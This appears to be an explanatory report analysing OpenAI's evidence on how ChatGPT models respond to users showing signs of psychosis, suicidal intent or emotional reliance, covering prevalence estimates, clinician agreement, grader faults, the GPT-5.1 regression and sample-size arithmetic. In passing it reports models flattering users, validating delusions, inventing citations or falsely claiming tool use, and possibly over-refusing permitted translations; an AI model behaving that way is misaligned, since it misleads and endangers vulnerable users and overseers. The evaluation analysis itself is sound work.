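OpenAI also published its first estimates of how common these conversations are.

| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

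The user count comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and was current at the time. OpenAI and its critics both described these conversations accurately. OpenAI called them extremely rare, and critics replied that even a small percentage could mean hundreds of thousands of people, as MyJoyOnline reported.

Adding the rows overstates the number of people because, as OpenAI notes, the groups overlap. Someone who shows signs of both suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance counts twice. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* added the rows and arrived at nearly three million people. By these estimates, the number of different people in a given week is between 1.2 million, if the largest group contains everyone in the others, and 2.96 million, if nobody belongs to more than one.

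The table's two shares for suicide are also defined differently. The share of users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The 1.2 million therefore leaves out people who only hint at such thoughts and those who discuss suicide without a plan or intent.

None of these figures measures how many people received a poor reply. The right number for estimating that is the live failure rate, which OpenAI did not release. Moore, in *Over one million people speak to ChatGPT about suicide every week*, instead combined the 1.2 million users with the 91% automated score and concluded that tens of thousands would get an undesirable response. That score comes from a challenge set, so it is a poor guide to how often the model fails among all users who mention suicide.

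Old estimates also remain in use. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (August 2026) applied the 0.15% to 900 million users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. This total is larger only because ChatGPT had more users, since the article reused the October 2025 share. OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed.

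The estimates also don't measure how many users are vulnerable. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation in which mental health professionals said that OpenAI might be understating the risk. They pointed to people prone to delusional thinking, who some studies suggest make up 5 to 15% of the population. The 0.07% figure is the share of users who show possible signs of an emergency in a given week, so the two figures don't conflict. But a chatbot that validates false beliefs could harm people in the larger group before they show any such signs.

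### Criticism of OpenAI's evidence

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021 and left the company in late 2024, responded with a New York Times essay the day after the announcement. Two weeks earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health issues and would allow erotic content for adults. Adler wrote that the company should "prove it".

Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users* quotes Adler calling the new statistics a "great first step" but objecting that they came "without comparison to rates from the past few months". OpenAI compared the replies of different versions, but Adler's objection concerns the share of users in distress, for which there was only one estimate. Better replies do not prove that fewer users are developing delusions or becoming dependent on the chatbot. DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a shortened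 version of the essay, includes Adler's proposal that OpenAI regularly report on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other safety problems.

Adler had also warned in an earlier post about relying on what AI companies choose to disclose, arguing that they are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Raicu quotes the post in *About Chatbot Psychosis* alongside OpenAI's headline claim of 65 to 80%. OpenAI published the clinicians' less flattering results in the same announcement, but put the most impressive live-traffic figures in the subtitle, where most readers would see them first.

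Three former US regulators objected more broadly in Georgetown Law (2025) that OpenAI did not describe in detail how it identified problematic conversations, commit to regular updates or explain why it left out other conditions, such as substance abuse. They called the results "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics". Their complaint about the omitted conditions is only partly fair, because OpenAI said it began with psychosis and mania as relatively common and very intense emergencies. They have a stronger case on method, because outsiders cannot check the live figures from the announcement.

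Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *LLMs and mental health*, doubt that lowering the rate of undesired replies is enough. They argue that someone with a psychiatric condition may misunderstand a reply that suits most people, and that developers can't predict every such case. They prefer a gradual release that starts with uses known to be safe, such as support for mild anxiety, and extends to more vulnerable people under continuing oversight. Their article also attributes the clinicians' figure of 39 to 52% to GPT-5.2, although the clinicians had tested the October version of GPT-5.

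Platformer welcomed the research but took the clinicians' figures as a sign that OpenAI "still has a ways to go", and hoped for new data within a year on whether the harms had become less common. OpenAI had already cautioned that future measurements might not be directly comparable with the October 2025 ones. Running older models on each new test makes their scores comparable with those of newer models. To compare the share of users in distress over time, OpenAI would also need to apply the new method to a sample of older conversations.

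## How clinicians graded GPT-5 against GPT-4o

For OpenAI's October 2025 evidence, psychiatrists and psychologists read more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental health situations: 677 about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, 630 about suicide and self-harm, and 507 about emotional reliance. They found 39 to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, which it called "fair" reliability.

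The graders came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 members of the pool had supported the research in the preceding months, and some had written ideal replies to mental health prompts. OpenAI calls the graders independent but does not say whether any of them had written these replies.

### What OpenAI left out

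OpenAI did not say whether the clinicians saw both versions' replies to the same prompts. If they didn't, GPT-4o may have had the harder conversations. OpenAI also did not say whether the review was blinded, so that graders didn't know which version had written each reply. A clinician who knows that a reply comes from the new, supposedly safer model may grade it more leniently. Even without labels, a clinician who uses ChatGPT might recognise a version by its style.

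The announcement also omits how many clinicians read each reply, how OpenAI settled disagreements and how many undesired replies each version gave. Without these details, outsiders can only guess how much chance affected the result. If each version wrote half of the 677 replies about psychosis and mania, and the clinicians objected to 40% of GPT-4o's, the 95% confidence interval for the 39% reduction would be roughly 23% to 51%. With the same split, if they objected to only 10%, the interval would run from a 64% reduction to a slight increase. The higher rate is more plausible because OpenAI chose difficult conversations.

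### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of replies on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be flattering, because two graders would often agree even if they never read the replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Take 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, and suppose that each grader marks 30% of replies undesirable. By chance, both would mark a reply undesirable 9% of the time (0.30 × 0.30) and desirable 49% of the time (0.70 × 0.70), so they would agree on 58% of replies. Kappa is then

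(0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.38.

Under the conventional labels given in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. OpenAI's label of "fair" would fit a kappa of 0.38, but OpenAI did not publish a kappa, and the 0.38 assumes that each grader marked 30% of the replies undesirable. If each grader marked half of them undesirable, the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48, which is moderate.

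Kappa can also be misleading when almost every reply gets the same rating. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97% of the time on one measure of conversation quality, yet kappa was −0.01. Nearly all the scores were perfect, so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. The same can happen with a safe chatbot that rarely fails. A useful report therefore gives the percentage agreement, kappa and the share of replies each grader marked undesirable.

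### How grading errors hide a regression

Grading errors shrink a regression just as they shrink an improvement. Suppose that every reply has a correct verdict and that each grader independently gets 15% of replies wrong. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745,

or about 74.5%. OpenAI's figures are therefore what one would expect if each clinician misjudged about one reply in seven.

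Now suppose that a new version is worse, and its true rate of undesirable replies rises from 20% to 30%. The graders catch 85% of the bad replies and wrongly object to 15% of the good ones, so the measured rates are

old version: 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.29

new version: 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.36

and the 10-point regression appears as 7 points. With 340 replies from each version, the margin of error on the difference is also about 7 points, so the developer could dismiss a real regression as chance. Perfect graders would have found a 10-point difference with a margin of 6.5.

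Having three clinicians judge each reply and taking the majority verdict can cut the error rate from 15% to about 6%, so the regression appears as almost 9 points. But this works only if the clinicians make their mistakes independently.

### Disagreements of principle

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from GPT-5 and three other models on eight five-point scales, such as empathy and severity of potential harm. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes beforehand and did not know which model had written each reply.

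The clinicians' agreement was poor on every scale. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Replies about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed, although developers most need clear judgments in these cases.

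In interviews, the three psychiatrists gave coherent but incompatible reasons for their ratings, so averaging the ratings produces a standard that none of them holds. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. The strictest emphasised the user's culture and gave high marks for boundaries only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, scoring 92% of replies 2 out of 5 on that scale.

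A grader's strictness matters less if the same people grade both versions. Across all scales, the most lenient psychiatrist's average was 0.55 points higher than the strictest one's. If the lenient psychiatrist had graded only the new version and the strict one only the old, the new version could have seemed half a point better without any real improvement.

Clinicians agree more when the questions are more concrete. VERA-MH, an open test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, is an example. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which pairs of clinicians gave matching ratings only 36 to 48% of the time, depending on what they were rating. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a later version, in which six clinicians filled in a 30-item form about 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians read each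 conversation without knowing which chatbot was involved.

This time any two clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time. With four possible ratings, chance would have produced about 28% agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that allows more than two graders, was 0.77. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and received feedback between rounds, which may have raised their agreement. Even so, their most common disagreement was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", the two ends of the scale.

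### Single ratings, choices and rubrics

OpenAI's clinicians appear to have rated single replies as desirable or undesirable. This design gives a failure rate for each version, which a developer needs to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. But the rate depends on what each grader counts as undesirable.

Graders can instead read both versions' replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A strict grader and a lenient one may then make the same choice, and small differences become easier to see. However, the winning reply may be unsafe. A new version could also win 60 of 100 comparisons by being slightly clearer and lose several of the others by endorsing a delusion. Graders may also prefer the more agreeable reply, as users did when they rated the sycophantic GPT-4o. Developers should at least hide the versions' names and vary which reply comes first.

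*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) found that automated graders can rank models more reliably than they score them. Three experts with psychiatric training and four automated graders rated replies to 1,000 conversations on a five-point scale. The automated graders ranked the models much as the experts did on guidance and informativeness, but they usually gave higher scores, by as much as 0.8 points for empathy. Their safety rankings were unreliable. The experts had given every model an average safety score of about 4.5 or more, so there was little difference to rank.

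A rubric breaks the judgement into specific criteria, such as whether the reply asks about immediate danger. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench has 5,262 criteria for 1,215 conversations. Rubrics can make graders much more consistent. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two automated graders rated the severity of errors in clinical notes without a rubric. They agreed 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.18. Two graders using a detailed rubric reached a kappa of 0.66, but they came from different model families and graded a larger set of cases, so the rubric may not explain the whole gain.

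The wording of a rubric also affects the scores. For example, a criterion might give full credit to a reply that suggests at least one of three options: a friend, a doctor or a crisis line. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split criteria like this into separate items and regraded the same replies. On the affected conversations in a general medical test, scores fell by up to 15.9 points. On MentalHealthBench, splitting all such criteria changed the overall scores by less than two points. The models stayed in the same order on both tests. A rubric with this flaw can still show which version is better, but a developer that rewrites it between releases has to regrade the old version to compare the two.

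### How well automated graders match people

Automated graders do most of the grading when versions are compared, so their agreement with clinicians matters even more than the clinicians' agreement with each other. OpenAI's October announcement does not report how often its automated grader agreed with the clinicians. On HealthBench, OpenAI's broader medical test, the automated grader matched doctors about as often as doctors matched one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

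Other researchers have published figures for mental health. Reese and colleagues studied replies to users with psychosis. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations with teenagers.

| Study | Human graders | Agreement among them | Automated grader's agreement with them |
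|---|---|---|---|
| *VERA-MH Concept Paper* | 15 clinicians | 36–48% | 41–60% |
| Reese and colleagues | 2 people without clinical training | Kappa 0.80 | Kappa 0.56–0.75 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians | Alpha 0.77 | Alpha 0.77–0.82 |
| Vowels and colleagues | 6 clinicians, including trainees | 89.4% | 94.2% |
| Mock and colleagues | 10 clinicians | At least two of three agreed on 93% | 91%; alpha 0.66 on the replies that needed a verdict |

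The highest percentages come partly from easy decisions. In SAFE-Teen, most of the decisions behind the 91% were about whether a criterion applied to a conversation. Only 58 comparisons involved judging a reply, and alpha for those was 0.66, just below the 0.67 that Jafari and colleagues cite as the minimum for drawing conclusions. In K-Bench, the automated grader matched the clinicians on every item about clinical judgement, but the tested models averaged 99.8 out of 100 in that area. On the severity of suicide risk, the grader matched the clinicians 77.5% of the time, and the clinicians matched one another only 65.7% of the time.

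Vowels and colleagues conclude that their automated grader agreed with the clinicians' consensus more consistently than the clinicians agreed with one another. That comparison favours the grader, because the consensus contains fewer errors than one person's ratings. If errors are independent and each item has two possible answers, the clinicians' 89.4% agreement with one another means that each clinician errs about 5.6% of the time. A grader with the same error rate would match the majority of three clinicians on about 93.6% of items, close to the 94.2% that the researchers found. The automated grader may therefore be about as accurate as one clinician.

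For a fairer comparison, Bentley and colleagues also treated the automated grader as one more clinician. Agreement barely changed, with an alpha of 0.76 instead of 0.77. This is the best evidence here that an automated grader can stand in for a clinician, at least when it uses a detailed form to grade simulated conversations about suicide.

Overall agreement can still hide the most dangerous mistakes. The four automated graders in that study caught only 77 to 85% of the cases that clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. An earlier VERA-MH grader never used the worst rating, which clinicians gave 7% of the time. Reese and colleagues combined the votes of three automated graders and found a kappa of 0.97 on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished a delusion. Such a grader could easily miss that a new version had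 started elaborating on users' delusions, though it would quickly detect that the version had stopped recommending help.

An automated grader's accuracy on an old model doesn't guarantee its accuracy on a new one. In Bentley and colleagues' study, one grader agreed closely with the clinicians on conversations with GPT-4o (alpha 0.92) but less closely on those with the newer Gemini 3 (0.71). The clinicians were also most consistent when grading GPT-4o, and they found longer, more complex replies harder to grade. The gap is uncertain because there were only 30 conversations per chatbot, but it is a reason to check the grader against clinicians again whenever a new model writes differently. Rerunning the automated grading can't replace that check, because the graders gave almost the same ratings each time and so would repeat most of their mistakes.

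### When a grader fault looks like a model change

Changing the grader can change every score. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, a stricter automated grader marked fewer criteria as met for every model. If a developer switched to such a grader between releases without regrading the old version, the new version would appear to have regressed.

In December 2025, OpenAI found a fault in a grader while testing GPT-5.2 on requests that combined text and images related to self-harm. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.936 and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.941, which suggested that each failed about 6% of the time. OpenAI's staff read the failures and saw that the grader had marked acceptable replies as unsafe. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 met the safety requirements for launch, and the company would fix the grader later.

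Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave the same two models scores of 0.984 and 0.986 for self-harm in its image tests. The most likely explanation is a corrected grader, but OpenAI does not explain the change, and it notes that it always tests the latest versions of its older models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.987, almost the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking's April score. Comparing it with GPT-5.2 Thinking's December score instead would suggest that failures had fallen by more than three-quarters.

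The GPT-5.5 card also shows an apparent regression on hateful content. The score fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.868 for GPT-5.5, so the failure rate more than doubled. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, so the grader had penalised GPT-5.5 for acceptable replies. The older model may have scored higher because it refused more of these requests, but OpenAI does not say so and did not publish a corrected score.

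Reading the failures can also confirm that part of a drop is real, which the score alone can't show. On a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878, down from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader but found that the rest appeared to be a real regression on requests for help with illicit activities.

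In all three cases, OpenAI describes reading the replies that failed. This is manageable because a score of 0.94 on 1,000 conversations leaves only 60 to read. But a grader that is too lenient passes replies that should fail. To find those, clinicians would also need to read a random sample of passing replies from both versions, without knowing which version produced each one. If they correct grades only among the new version's failures, its score can only go up, while the old version's score will still include the grader's mistakes.

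## Rare failures and the GPT-5.1 regression of November 2025

A developer that has checked its grader can be fairly sure whether a new version does worse on a hard test. Finding out whether ordinary users also get worse replies is much harder, because bad replies to people in distress are so rare. OpenAI faced this problem when it released GPT-5.1 on November 12, 2025, less than six weeks after its October GPT-5 update for users in distress. On OpenAI's challenge set, GPT-5.1 lost part of the October improvement, but the live measurements partly disagreed and were too imprecise to settle whether ordinary users were getting worse replies.

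### The drop on the challenge set

OpenAI ran the old and new versions of its Instant and Thinking models on the same conversations. The table gives the not_unsafe scores, with failure rates in brackets.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August | 0.251 (74.9%) | 0.688 (31.2%) |
| GPT-5 Instant, October | 0.944 (5.6%) | 0.986 (1.4%) |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 (11.7%) | 0.945 (5.5%) |
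| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 (53.4%) | 0.812 (18.8%) |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 (31.6%) | 0.785 (21.5%) |

OpenAI called each of the two drops in the Instant model's scores "a slight regression" and noted that GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August version. Both statements are fair, but failures roughly doubled on mental health and nearly quadrupled on emotional reliance compared with the October version.

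The Thinking model's failures on mental health fell by about 41%, but its failures on emotional reliance rose by about 14%. Its failure rate on requests for self-harm instructions rose from 2.1% to 5.0%, an increase OpenAI did not mention in its commentary on the scores.

*GPT-5.1 follows custom instructions and glazes*, a commentary on the release, noted the regression but said the changes between August and October had been much bigger than the move to GPT-5.1. It was more critical of the new model's tone, especially in a sample reply to someone embarrassed about spilling coffee, which it described as flattery. Training for warmth is one possible cause of the lower scores.

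Chance is an unlikely explanation if the test was large, but OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations in each category on the GPT-5.1 card. With 1,000 per category, roughly the size it had described in October, the 95% range for the rise in failures would be about 4 to 9 percentage points on mental health and 3 to 6 on emotional reliance. With only 200, both rises would barely exceed what chance could produce. Some categories may be even smaller. The personal data scores on this card and the next are all 0.931, 0.966 or 1.000, which match 27, 28 and 29 passes out of 29.

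The apparent size of the regression also depends on which system card is used for the October version's scores. In its October card, OpenAI gave that version 0.926 on mental health and 0.976 on emotional reliance, both slightly lower than in the November card. GPT-5.1 Instant's mental health failures are 58% higher than the October version's using the October card's score, but 109% higher using the November card's. The August version's emotional reliance score changed even more between the two cards, from 0.507 to 0.688, so OpenAI had probably changed the test or the grading.

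### When to use points and when to use ratios

OpenAI called the regression "slight", which makes sense in percentage points. The October update had raised the mental health score by 69 points, and GPT-5.1 Instant lost 6 of them. On emotional reliance, it lost 4 of the 30 points gained. The new version kept around nine-tenths of the improvement, even though it failed two to four times as often as the version it replaced.

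Percentage points are most useful when the test conversations represent ordinary use, because they then show how many more people are affected. A rise of 6 points would mean 6 more poor replies in every 100 sensitive conversations. The same rise on a challenge set can't be converted into a number of people.

When scores are close to perfect, the ratio between failure rates is more informative than the difference between scores. On emotional reliance, the October version failed about 1 in 71 conversations and GPT-5.1 Instant failed about 1 in 18, a large change that looks small when reported as a drop from 0.986 to 0.945. The ratio may also carry over to ordinary use if the new version is worse by the same factor on easy and hard conversations, but that isn't guaranteed.

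A ratio can also make a small change look large. Both the public and health professionals find treatments more convincing when they see the relative figure, according to *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, a paper on teaching people to interpret medical risks. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, a study of readers of a BBC news story, notes that people given only a relative risk have to estimate the starting risk themselves.

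Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. GPT-5.1 Instant's pass rate on mental health fell by 6.5% in relative terms, while its failure rate rose by 109%. Reporting that the failure rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% lets readers work out either comparison.

### What the live tests found

OpenAI also compared the versions in A/B tests before the full launch. It published only the direction of each change and a rough level of confidence, without failure rates, margins of error or the number of users.

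| Area | Model | Challenge set | Live test | Confidence in live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Instant | Worse | Slightly better | Low |
| Mental health | Thinking | Better | Slightly better | Low |
| Emotional reliance | Instant | Worse | Worse | Low |
| Emotional reliance | Thinking | Slightly worse | Better | High |
| Suicide or self-harm | Instant | Slightly better | No change | Low |
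| Suicide or self-harm | Thinking | Same or worse | Better | Low |

The evidence for a regression is strongest for emotional reliance in the Instant model, where both methods indicate one. Their results conflict on mental health, but a low-confidence improvement is weak evidence against a clear drop on the challenge set. The true live rate could have improved, stayed the same or worsened.

The only live result with high confidence was the Thinking model's improvement on emotional reliance. It also contradicts the offline challenge set, where the model's score fell by 2.7 points. With 1,000 conversations, chance alone could easily produce a drop that size, so the conflict may not be real, and the live result deserves more weight here.

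Even without any error, the two methods could disagree. Suppose that 95% of sensitive conversations in live use are fairly easy and 5% are as hard as those in the challenge set. A new version cuts failures on the easy ones from 2% to 1.5%, but failures on the hard ones rise from 5.6% to 11.7%. The overall failure rates are then

old version: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 5.6% ≈ 2.2%

new version: 0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 11.7% ≈ 2.0%

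and the live rate improves although the hard cases have become twice as dangerous. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's offline conversations really are much harder than ordinary ones.

Users may also behave differently with a new version. An A/B test starts with similar groups of people, but a more conversational model might encourage its users to confide more. The two versions would then answer different messages, which can't happen when the conversations are fixed in advance.

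OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and said it would continue the live measurements for more precision. The results would help it decide whether to add further protections, such as routing some conversations to safer models.

### How many messages a live test needs

The number of messages needed to detect a rare failure can be calculated in advance. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for comparing two rates:

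*n* = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *n* is the number of messages for each version, *p* is the average of the two failure rates and *d* is the difference between them. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two failure rates were really the same, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of size *d* four times out of five.

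OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or 1 in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It did not publish how often the replies fail, so assume that a tenth of them do. The old version then fails on 1 message in 100,000. If the new version fails twice as often, *p* is 0.000015 and *d* is 0.00001, which gives

*n* = 2 × 0.000015 × 0.999985 × 7.85 / 0.00001² ≈ 2.4 million.

The test therefore needs about 2.4 million messages for each version, and would find around 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one. This assumes a detector that finds every failure and raises no false alarms. Detecting smaller changes or rarer failures requires many more messages.

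| Share of sensitive messages with a poor reply | To detect a doubling | To detect a 50% rise | To detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 million | 7.8 million | 43 million |
| 1% | 24 million | 78 million | 430 million |

After a full launch, OpenAI could collect 2.4 million messages quickly. Collecting that many before launch is harder, because a small A/B test is meant to limit how many people use a version that may be worse. A challenge set needs far fewer conversations because all of them are relevant. About 200 per version are enough to detect a rise in failures from 10% to 20%.

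Live tests work much better for common failures. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1 Thinking had been deceptive in 7.7% of live traffic and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 1.6%. Deception included behaviour such as inventing citations or claiming to have used a tool when the model had not. By the same formula, about 190 replies per version would be enough to detect that difference.

As models improve, even a challenge set can become too small to detect changes in how often they fail. Kaur (2026) calculated in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that detecting a fall in harmful replies from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model. AdvBench, a widely used 520-prompt safety test, would detect that fall only about 23% of the time. The October GPT-5 failed in 1.4% of the conversations on emotional reliance. If the next version had failed in 2.8%, a test with 1,000 conversations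 would have missed the doubling about four times in ten.

### Several messages from one person

The formula treats every message as independent, but one person with a delusion may send dozens of similar messages in an evening. If the chatbot handles the first badly, it may well handle the others badly too. Twenty-four failures could then come from conversations with three people, which is much weaker evidence than failures affecting 24 different people.

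In a small example from Zhou and colleagues, the standard formula gave a sample size of 1,440 user sessions, but almost 4,000 were needed once they allowed for the similarity between sessions from the same user. In one real experiment, the same correction increased the planned duration from one week to four.

A common approximation, which Kaur also uses, multiplies the sample size by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

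where *m* is the average number of messages per person and *r* measures how similar one person's results are. With 10 messages per person and a modest similarity of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and the 2.4 million messages become about 4.5 million.

Developers often leave out the information needed for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on an older model, Claude 2, which gave a harmful reply to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so outsiders can't work out the failure rate per reply.

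### When a test finds no failures

A small live test may find no failures at all. The usual way to interpret this is the rule of three. If a test of *n* independent messages finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/*n*. The rule comes from asking how high the rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

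For example, if a test found no failures in 100,000 messages, the upper limit would be 3 in 100,000. That is three times the failure rate assumed above for the old version, so the test could not rule out that the rate had doubled. A version that failed on 2 messages in 100,000 would still show no failures in such a test about 14% of the time. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 messages with no failures.

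Drug regulators use the same rule when a clinical trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, warns that a drug may still cause a side effect that did not appear in a trial. It also notes that the rule can make such a side effect seem more common than it is, because 3/*n* is an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower.

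The rule also applies to perfect scores on a challenge set. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 1.000 on personal data, but if that test had only 29 conversations, the failure rate on similar conversations could be as high as 10%. Kaur adds that this upper limit applies only to conversations like those in the test. Without evidence that real users write similar messages, a perfect score does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate in live use.

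### Why most alarms are false

To measure failures in live use, a developer first has to find the relevant messages, usually with an automated detector. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are relevant. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant messages that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of irrelevant messages that it does not flag.

Take a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and give it one million messages, of which 100 show signs of psychosis or mania. It finds 99 of the 100. But it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 messages, which is 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is

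99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

so only about 1% of its alarms are right. For half the alarms to be right, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.99%.

OpenAI acknowledged this trade-off in October 2025, writing that it had to "tolerate some false positives" to get useful recall. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but probably miss more people who express distress indirectly.

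Researchers who try to predict suicide have the same problem. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, explain that studies of rare outcomes must be very large, and that even then most warnings are false. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies and estimated that where 0.01% of people die by suicide in a year, an algorithm slightly better than the average in those studies would be right in about 0.1% of its warnings. Detecting distress in a message should be easier than predicting a death months later, but rarity has the same effect on both.

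A second check can remove many of the false alarms. The developer could have a slower, more accurate model read the 10,098 flagged messages, then have clinicians read the ones it still flags. But the second check can't recover relevant messages that the first detector missed. It is also hard to find out how many were missed, because in this example only one of the roughly 990,000 unflagged messages is relevant.

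### How false alarms hide a regression

False alarms also make two versions look more alike. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. They give the relation between the true rate and the measured one:

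measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a detector flags poor replies to users with signs of psychosis or mania. It catches 99% of these replies and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 other messages. If the true failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the measured rate rises only from about 11 to 12 in 100,000. Detecting this change takes about 18 million messages per version, compared with 2.4 million for a perfect detector. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it takes about 1.6 billion.

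Rearranging the formula gives a corrected estimate of the true rate, but the developer needs to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If that rate rose from 10 to 11 in 100,000 because the new version wrote in a different style, the result would look almost exactly like a doubling of real failures. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues treat sudden increases as suspect, relabel the same content, and have experts check the items that most influence the result.

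Pinterest also samples risky content more often. It then gives less weight in the final estimate to items that were more likely to be chosen, so the estimate still represents everything users saw. In three policy areas, oversampling risky content made the share of rule-breaking items in the sample 6 to 11 times as high. A chatbot developer could select conversations the same way, so people or expensive models would have to read far fewer of them.

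Small changes are hard to detect even for fairly common content. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, studied Pinterest's A/B tests for types of content that made up roughly 1 to 4% of views, at least 100 times the share of ChatGPT messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Measuring each version once could not detect relative changes of 2 to 5%, but estimating the difference every day and combining the results could. OpenAI could also use this method after a launch.

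### What GPT-5.2 recovered

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, a month after GPT-5.1. It wrote that the new models "especially improve" on suicide and self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. The scores support this claim for mental health in both models, but for emotional reliance only in the Thinking model.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 |
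| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.995 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.915 | 0.955 |

The Instant model's failure rate on mental health fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, well below the October GPT-5's 5.6%. Its failure rate on emotional reliance rose slightly, from 5.5% to 6.2%. Chance could easily explain that rise, but the rate was still clearly above the October version's 1.4%. Comparing the two cards is fairly safe because GPT-5.1 Instant has exactly the same two scores on both, though scores from separate cards are often not comparable.

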